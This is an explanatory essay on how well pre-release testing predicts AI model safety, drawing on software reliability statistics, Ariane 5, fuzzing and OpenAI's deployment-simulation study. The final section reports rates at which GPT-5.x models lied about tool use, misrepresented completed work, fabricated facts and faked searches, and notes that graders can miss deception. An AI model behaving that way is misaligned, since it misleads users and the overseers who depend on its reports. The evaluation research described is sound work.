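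Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, adds that the testing agencies differ. The FDA is a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft order assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work is secret by default. Görgen wrote before the signing, but the signed order keeps the classified tests and lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy may be sensible when a test shows how to break into computers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the evidence behind a favourable result.

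Others have proposed imitating the FDA more closely. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering approval regulation for frontier models, but says that governments should first pursue several other measures that would make it workable.

### A part in thousands of products

Most companies that use AI pay for access to someone else's model and put it inside an email program, a customer service line or a tool for programmers. For these buyers the model is a component, and there is a good economic case for testing it once, before anyone buys it.

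The case depends on all the products sharing the same part. Suppose a company sells 10,000 products, each with one chip, and 1% of the chips are defective. About 100 products will have a bad chip. Now suppose that 10,000 products all use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious fault. The average number of affected products is again 100, but there is a 99% chance that none of them has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do.

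Deming's rule for inspecting parts can be adapted to this situation. Let P be the chance that the model has a serious fault and d the chance that a test finds the fault if it is there. Let N be the number of products that use the model, b the average loss the fault would cause in each, and C the cost of the test. One test before sale is worth its cost if

d × P × N × b > C

As an invented example, suppose P is 1%, d is 50%, N is 10,000 and b is $50,000. The test would save the buyers an average of $2.5 million in total, so it would be worth paying $1 million for it. But each buyer would save only $250 on average, so if buyers considered only their own losses, none would pay for a serious test.

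Many buyers could not run the tests themselves. Finding out whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon takes expertise in chemistry, which a company that builds email software is unlikely to have. Sullivan and colleagues report Atalla's view that the developer should test the model before distributing it and that outside specialists should examine some of the risks. Buyers also usually have no access to a version without safeguards, so they cannot measure everything the model can do. If they found a fault in the weights of a model they reach only through the developer's service, they would have to ask the developer to correct it.

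Atalla does not think the early test is enough. Once a company decides to use a model to help people write emails, it knows who the users will be and what they will want to do, and it should test the finished product with them in mind. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports similar advice from specialists in genome editing and nanoscience, who found it hard to set limits on risk for a general technology before anyone had applied it. Microsoft develops AI and sells products based on it, so it has an interest in where the law places testing duties.

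### Can a model be safe apart from its use?

The calculation above assumes that a fault in the model does harm in every product. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption for many of the risks that worry people. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay on the website now called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that asking whether a model is safe usually requires knowing how people will use it.

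Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model is not given. A developer could ensure that a model never writes a phishing email only by making it refuse to write any emails, which would also block a great deal of legitimate work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be elsewhere, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

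They allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They still value red teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to lead it, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot remove will have to admit that it is releasing a dangerous model.

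Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that deciding which belongs where takes careful judgement. This seems right, and later events have strengthened his case. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work, but by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices with biological weapons. Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software is also a property of the model, and testers could measure it without knowing who the users would be.

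How much harm such an ability does still depends on the product. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the example of an app that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable its model is, the app can only classify photographs of food. The example is persuasive for a product that limits its model so tightly, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent that can run programs and send messages, because that product gives the model most of its power to do harm.

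### The loss of Ariane 5

The best-known case of tested software that failed in a new setting is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, traced the loss to a device that measured the rocket's position and movement. The device's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

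One part of that software aligned the device's sensors before launch. It had no use after liftoff but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way more than ten years earlier so that an older Ariane could restart its countdown quickly after a late hold, which was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to alter software that worked.

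Ariane 5 also picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed rose above 32,767, the largest value the program could store for it. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but they protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They had reasoned that the other three could never grow so large. On Ariane 5 one of them did, and the device shut itself down.

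The rocket's backup device had identical hardware and software, and it had already failed for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. A spare protects a rocket against a random breakdown in one unit, but not against a mistake that both units share. Similarly, a company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another copy's work is not protected against mistakes that both copies share.

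The supplier had tested the device rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's flight path, because the written specification did not include it. When engineers simulated whole flights, they replaced the real device with a software imitation. Lions found their reasons technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use or separate tests had proved the device fit for Ariane 5. The inquiry recommended complete simulations before every mission, with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*).

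The Ariane 5 failure supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on use, since the same code was safe in one rocket and disastrous in another. But testing a component can still be useful. The inquiry concluded that a ground test of the device alone would have revealed the fault if the testers had fed it Ariane 5's expected flight data. That test required knowing the new use, and there was only one, which the project had planned for years. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot get equivalent data for every product that will use it. It could at least declare the model's limits, as the inquiry suggested suppliers of critical equipment should have to do, so that buyers know when they are going beyond what anyone has tested.

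### Deming's argument applied to AI

If tests on the model cannot cover every use, developers might do better to build models that fail less often. The Futurium post uses Deming's advice to stop depending on inspection for quality to make this argument. It calls red teaming, evaluations and filters necessary but insufficient, because they look for failures after training has produced the conditions for them.

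The post's main historical example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing moved the engines forward, which changed how the aircraft handled, and then tried to compensate with software, pilot training and documentation. Two crashes killed 346 people. The post describes this as a design flaw that inspection could not remove. The case is also a warning about type approval, because the American regulator had certified the aircraft as a modification of a much older one.

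The post proposes its author's own technique, ATLAS, which is meant to keep a model's internal activity stable during training and correct it during use. The post presents no results for ATLAS, so its claim that such methods will make today's testing obsolete is unsupported. It also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training, as a form of inspection. This stretches the term, because although the ratings are based on observed behaviour, the training then changes the model. When Anthropic found early versions of Mythos Preview misbehaving and changed the model's training in response, it was using inspection as Deming wanted factories to use it, to improve the process.

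In a comment below the post, Remy Wehrung accepts that inspection has limits but doubts that better design will replace it. Wehrung argues that mature, high-stakes industries combine safe design with monitoring during operation and oversight after release. Aviation is an example, and its safety record is exceptionally good despite the 737 MAX. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives a technical reason to combine methods. Mathematical proofs about a network, monitoring while it runs, and limits built into the surrounding system each meet only some of the requirements for certifying the network.

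Manufacturers of medical devices also test them before sale and keep collecting evidence afterwards, and for devices that use AI the later evidence can move a product into a higher or lower risk category, as the lawyer Timo Minssen explains in the podcast by Sullivan and colleagues. But the specialists in medicines whom Microsoft consulted saw a possible trade-off between heavy testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. A law that required expensive tests before an AI model's release could leave a regulator with fewer staff to monitor it afterwards.

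### Which parts of the comparison hold

The manufacturing argument is strongest on the value of finding a fault early. A serious fault in a widely used model reaches thousands of products at once, and the developer is better placed than any buyer to look for it. The argument is weaker when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can correct the model for every customer in one update, whereas a car maker has to recall each car. But if the developer has published the weights for download, it cannot recall or correct the copies that other people hold, so a test before release is the last chance to keep a fault out of them.

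A factory can discard a faulty unit cheaply, but an AI developer whose model wrongly fails a test may lose months of work, and its customers have to wait for the product. False alarms therefore matter much more for AI models than for factory units, and a failed test would usually have to lead to further investigation, retraining or limits on access.

Passing a test before release also cannot certify a model for uses that nobody has specified. The test can provide evidence about a dangerous ability or a tendency that appears in many settings, but the makers of individual products would still have to test what they build. How much a compulsory test of the model would add depends largely on d, the chance that it finds a serious fault when one exists. Experience with testing aircraft, medicines and microchips cannot provide an estimate of d for AI, so the estimate has to come from experience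 with testing software and AI models.

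## What can testing find in ordinary software, and what can it not show?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli start from the fact that software does not wear out. A program has its faults from the beginning and keeps them until somebody removes them. A fault does no harm until the program receives an input that triggers it. Failures seem random because nobody can predict when such an input will arrive, but the program will fail again if exactly the same circumstances recur.

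Testers search for inputs that trigger faults, but they can rarely try every input. Even a program that only adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would take 585 years to check them all.

A passed software test is direct evidence about one input only. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's behaviour is not continuous. A bridge that can carry ten tonnes can also carry nine, but a program that works when someone enters 10 may fail when they enter 9. The paper also explains that programs fail because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than too much stress. Factories can heat chips to make weak ones fail sooner, but there is no equivalent for software.

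### Crashes, known functions and regressions

Tests work best on failures that are easy to trigger and recognise. If a program crashes whenever someone opens an ordinary file, almost any test will reveal the crash, and the tester does not need to know the correct output. Tests also work well for functions with known right answers. A tester can give a payroll program a salary and a tax code, then compare its result with an accountant's.

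A regression is a fault that occurs when a change to a program breaks something that used to work. Programmers guard against regressions by keeping their old tests and running them again after every change. When they fix a fault, they usually add a test that would have caught it. A computer can run thousands of these tests in minutes, but they catch regressions only in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

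### Faults that need a combination of conditions

A program with 30 on/off settings has more than a billion possible configurations. Testers can try far fewer if most faults depend on only a few settings at a time, and researchers at NIST found that they do. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two conditions triggered most failures. Progressively fewer failures required three or more conditions, and all or nearly all required at most six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the work grew out of a 2001 paper on medical devices, whose failures depended on one to four conditions.

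One of NIST's examples is a fault that appears only if the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. Testing every pair of values would expose it, and one test covers many pairs. Three on/off settings, A, B and C, have eight configurations, but testers can cover every pair of values in four tests: everything off, A and B on, A and C on, and B and C on. Those four tests would miss a fault that appears only when all three settings are on. NIST therefore recommends covering every combination of four to six values. In several studies this found every fault that exhaustive testing found, although NIST does not guarantee that it always will.

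The studies relied on failures that people had noticed and reported, so they may underrepresent faults that rarely appear because they need many conditions. The method also needs a list of settings and their possible values, which is easy to write for a printer but not for a browser that has to display any web page.

### Timing and security faults

Some faults depend on timing. Suppose two people each try to withdraw $80 from a shared account that holds $100. If the bank's program checks the balance for both requests before it subtracts either amount, both withdrawals go through. Programmers call this a race condition. A test may pass a thousand times and fail only when the computer is busy. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) notes that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions such as what other programs are doing.

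Testing can miss even a fairly frequent timing fault. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) report in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that the Space Shuttle's software had one when it was first delivered. The chance of a synchronisation error at start-up was more than one in a hundred.

Security faults are hard to find because ordinary users may never send the strange input that triggers one, so a program can appear to work for years. An attacker looks for that input deliberately. Testing a program the way customers normally use it therefore reveals little about its security.

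### Code coverage and fuzzing

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Tests cannot expose a fault in code they never run, so low coverage is a warning. High coverage is less informative. For example, if a line divides a restaurant bill by the number of diners, a single test with four diners covers that line, but the program will still fail when somebody enters zero.

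Fuzzing tests a program with far more inputs than a person could write. A fuzzer generates random or slightly altered inputs, feeds them to the program and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also keep any input that reaches new code and alter it further. Google (2017) reported early results from OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software, which was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. Google said the service had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 possible security vulnerabilities, and often caught regressions within hours of the changes that caused them.

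Seventeen of those vulnerabilities were in the video program FFmpeg. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw that Anthropic announced in April 2026 already existed when Google was fuzzing the program in 2017. Most random inputs could run the faulty line without creating the conditions that made it fail, so five million runs did not expose the flaw.

### How do testers know that an answer is wrong?

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. Fuzzers can simply check for crashes, because a crash is almost always a failure. A flood forecast is harder to check, because its programmers wrote the program to get answers they did not already have. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer can also take much longer than producing it. The problem is worse for AI models, which often write text in response to prompts that have no single right answer.

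Programmers have partial substitutes for an oracle. They can check a property that every right answer must have, such as a sorted list containing the same items as the original. They can also run two programs that different people wrote for the same task and investigate any differences in the results.

Comparing the outputs of separately written versions of a program misses an error when the versions give the same wrong answer, and separate programmers make related mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood adds that this could happen even if no programmer influenced another, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

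### What did earlier tests miss?

Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In 2026, developers used AI models to look for bugs in software that people had tested for many years, and the results gave some idea of how much those tests had missed.

Firefox is a good example because both Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed it heavily. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company later fixed 271 of that model's findings in Firefox 150, including 180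 of high severity. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

One of the flaws was 15 years old and another was 20. Some needed an elaborate sequence of actions. In one case, the attacker had to flood a connection with thousands of security certificates to lengthen the brief moment during which two processes could interfere with each other. Another flaw, which fuzzers had missed for years, had a very short trigger. A web page could add more than 65,535 rows to a table and exceed the largest number the browser could store in 16 bits, much as a speed reading had exceeded the limit in Ariane 5's software.

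The models did well partly because they could both read code and run tests. Mozilla had earlier asked older models, such as GPT-4, to look for flaws by reading alone, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer setup let a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, then drop the suspicion if nothing went wrong. Existing tools that detect memory errors could be used to judge whether a test had exposed one. The AI contributed mainly by choosing much better inputs than a fuzzer does.

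Anthropic has run a similar search of open-source software. Its models had flagged 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities by 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the people who maintain the software, some without an outside review, and knew of fixes for 629.

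The security company VulnCheck doubts that the confirmation rate means much. Five months into the project, it counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings in Anthropic's public record than fixed ones. It also cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

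Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic's confirmed total includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many new problems need repair. The count of 629 fixes is more cautious, but it understates the number of real flaws because many maintainers are volunteers and some have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Even the lower figure means that earlier tests and reviews had left several hundred faults in software people were using.

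These figures don't give a detection rate for the earlier tests. Calculating one would require knowing how many flaws those tests caught and how many remain undiscovered, and Mozilla says it has not found them all. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Such researchers are scarce, so most of the code had never received that much expert attention.

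### What does formal proof add?

Each test checks a program on only one input. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do and prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. A computer can check each step of the proof.

A well-known example is CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, so a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program misbehave. Leroy's team proved that the instructions CompCert produces do what the original code specifies. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested several compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in the parts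 that the proof covered, though they did find bugs in other parts.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such cases existed yet. CompCert shows that they were too pessimistic about the method's future. Their more basic objection, that engineers prove things about a description of the program and its surroundings and this description may be wrong, still applies. A perfect proof that Ariane 5's guidance software met its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification left out the rocket's flight path.

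Proofs can also contain mistakes, although computer checking makes this less likely. Littlewood notes that if a proof is wrong, engineers learn nothing from it about how often the program fails. Engineers who have a proof therefore still have a reason to run tests.

### How many tests are enough?

If a program is too complicated to prove correct, testers can try to estimate how often it fails. Let p be the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that testers see at least one failure is therefore

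1 − (1 − p)^n

If a program fails once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of producing a failure. A million tests have a 63% chance, and it takes about three million to reach 95%.

Testers can turn this reasoning around when every test passes. They look for the value of p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, approximately. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

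p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. This means a program with a higher failure probability would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

Three million passed tests support the claim that a program fails less than once in a million uses. Over a billion uses, that claim still allows up to 1,000 failures. There may be far fewer, or none, but the tests cannot show which. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. Littlewood calculates that engineers need about 4,600 passed tests to claim with that confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to claim less than once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test series of the longer kind on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

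Whether testing can give enough assurance depends on how often people will use the product. Bertolino and Strigini compare three products over their whole lives. The last column below applies the 3/n formula to their examples:

| Product | Uses over its life | Failure probability per use | Chance of at least one failure | Passed tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system of a nuclear reactor | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 3,000 |
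| Flight-critical system in one type of airliner | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 30% | 30 million |
| Critical system in one model of car | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 95% | 3 billion |

The shutdown system needs only modest reliability, because it is expected to be used twice a year for 30 years. The car's software would probably fail somewhere even if it met a standard a million times stricter.

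The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Testers can sometimes arrange this, for example by simulating flights or reactor faults. But the same program can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one setting to another. If an input that causes a failure is common in use but never appears in the tests, the bound will be wrong however large n is.

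### A million years of testing

Aviation regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from each of an airliner's critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even this standard leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The chance across all systems is higher, because each aircraft has many critical ones.

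Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. A program that only just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. The testers would expect to wait

- 1.14 million years with one copy;
- 114,000 years with 10 copies;
- 114 years with 10,000 copies.

These are the average waits for a single failure, and one failure is too little evidence for a good estimate. Testers would need about three times as long to have 95% confidence from a test without failures.

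Programs that handle inputs less often are easier to test. If a program handles one input an hour and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time Butler and Finelli calculated falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. At one input a day, it falls to 1.3 years. This does not help with a flight-control program, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

### Does fixing the bugs rescue the method?

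When a program fails a test, developers usually fix the fault and continue testing, so the program should improve. Statisticians have built reliability growth models that use the times between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. If the trend is steady, such a prediction might remove the need to test the final version for a million years.

Butler and Finelli applied this idea to an earlier experiment with six programs. One program initially failed on almost every input. Its failure probability was 98% after the first recorded fix, 11% after the second and 0.26% after the third, but it had only fallen to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. At that rate, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs,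 the estimated time to find the last necessary bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run it for 6,380 seconds and expected the next failure in 289 seconds. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 seconds, nearly 12 times as long, but the expected time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

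Littlewood reports that about a third of the faults in large IBM programs would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. No test team could expect to find a particular one of these faults, but if customers ran the program on 5,000 machines, they would encounter each one about once a year.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The growth models mostly assume that fixes work, or average out the ones that don't. Littlewood thinks this may be acceptable for ordinary software, but for a safety-critical program the cautious approach is to treat the repaired version as new and count only the tests it has passed since the last fix. That removes the advantage the growth models were meant to provide.

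### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a different route. They asked what a person should believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, if the person had no opinion about it beforehand. Under their assumptions, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

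A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without one.

Engineers may have reasons to trust a program before they test it, such as a simple design or the company's good record. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but they calculate how strong that prior trust would have to be. If a program needs a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure and engineers can test it for only 1,000, they practically have to believe it will meet that requirement before they start testing.

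A company's record rarely justifies that belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the estimate is 92%. This estimate also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two software projects are.

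The aviation software standard of the time avoided the problem by prescribing good engineering practice instead of a numerical target for software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating such errors. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not show that a program has reached the failure rate an aircraft needs. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, does recommend statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that demonstrating extreme reliability this way is very difficult.

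The argument concerns what engineers can know before a product enters service, and it does not settle how reliable the product is. By 2000, Littlewood had acknowledged that the safety records of recent airliners bore out engineers' earlier claims about them. But competent engineers had also been wrong, for example about Ariane 5.

### Combining tests with a simple backup

Engineers can sometimes support a stronger claim by changing the design. Sizewell B has a main shutdown system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler backup that uses no software. Nobody could credibly claim that the main system has no faults, but a simple backup might have none, and engineers may be able to estimate the chance that it does not.

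Littlewood gives a calculation for this kind of design. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a design fault. The calculation assumes the worst, that a faulty backup would always fail when the main system does. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the probability that both fail is at most

10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6

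Testing the whole arrangement to that level would take about three million demands without a failure, whereas testing the main system to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The rest of the assurance comes from the backup's simplicity, which engineers can examine directly. The 1% is hard to justify, however. Bertolino and Strigini note that even where perfection is plausible, nobody is collecting the statistics that would support a figure.

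### What faster computers changed

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited an argument they had first made about 20 years earlier. They still thought there were limits to what engineers could credibly claim about a system before people used it. Some requirements had since become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B.

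But computers had become much faster and cheaper, so engineers could simulate very large numbers of tests. Butler and Finelli had assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a complete critical system. A million simulated copies running at normal speed would reach the pair's figure of 10 billion hours in just over a year.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other doubts then matter more, including whether the test set-up and the oracle are trustworthy. The 3/n formula shows why. If the oracle recognises only a share d of the failures, and misses the rest at random, the bound rises to

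p ≈ 3/(d × n)

An oracle that misses half the failures doubles the bound, and testers can compensate by running twice as many tests. But if the oracle always misses a particular kind of failure, running more tests provides no further evidence about it. A mistake in the simulator causes the same problem, because every test repeats the mistake.

Littlewood and Strigini said they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had often attributed one to their 1993 paper. They added that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. A nuclear protection program may be a few lines of code that run without an operating system, while air traffic control depends on many large programs that interact. With the same testing budget, engineers can gather much stronger evidence about the nuclear program than about the air traffic control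 system.

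## How well do tests before release predict an AI model's behaviour after it?

Statistical testing of software assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Nobody has such a sample for an AI model before its release, but a company with a popular older model has a large record of how people used that one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used the record held by their employer, OpenAI, to forecast how often its new models would misbehave. They then measured the same behaviours in the same way after release, so their study is unusually direct evidence of how well such forecasts work.

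### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Most safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or chose because they were likely to make a model fail. Such prompts can show that a model is able to fail, but they reveal little about how often it will. Williams and colleagues instead took a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply.

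Another AI model grades each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with a violent crime or a reply that reinforces a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000 for one kind of misbehaviour, that rate is the forecast. An automated audit also searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour outside these 20. After release, the same grader uses the same instructions to grade a sample of the new model's real replies.

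The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The earliest conversations were with GPT-5, so the forecasts are for the three later models. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, other companies' products, programming work and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

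The simulation also stops after one reply, whereas a real user might react to a bad answer in a way that leads to a worse one. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had a set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours. In 13 cases over the three releases, one of the nine became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%). The challenging prompts did so in seven (54%), little better than chance.

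Three of the prompts' six misses concerned support for extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so they could not show a change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the prompts in seven. Counting these misses is fair, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing models. But 13 cases are too few to show how large the simulation's advantage is. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

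OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts typically differed from the actual rates by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and supported extremism in fewer than five. Any forecast that reflected this difference would correlate well with the outcome. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts and GPT-5.2's old rates each have a correlation of just under 0.9 with GPT-5.4's actual rates.

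### Would it have been as good to assume no change?

Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat a very simple guess, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast with the formula

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number of those replies that the grader flagged. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores lower when it made the observed number of flags more likely. The simulation scored better than the simple guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the study found no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

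Six of the 20 behaviours show how this happened. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

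The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have inferred from the old rate. It also predicted that fabrication would halve, but fabrication rose. These two results almost cancel out in the overall score.

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had run a search. The rate of this behaviour roughly tripled, though the simulation had forecast that it would nearly disappear. The true rate was 21 times the forecast, while the simple guess was too low by a factor of only about three.

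The simulation was more accurate than the simple guess for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer does not know before release which behaviours will change.

To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since corrected this. Better software would not remove all the uncertainty, because rates also change while a model is in use, and these changes were typically larger than those from one release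 to the next.

The only forecasts the team made before a release performed less well than its main figures suggest. It worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after release. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the simple guess or the challenging prompts. The April forecasts at first clearly beat the prompts, but the team later found and disclosed an error that had made the prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it left a borderline result (p = 0.047).

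Using the same grader before and after release also has a drawback. If the grader overlooks some kind of deception, it will do so both times, and the forecast will still look accurate.

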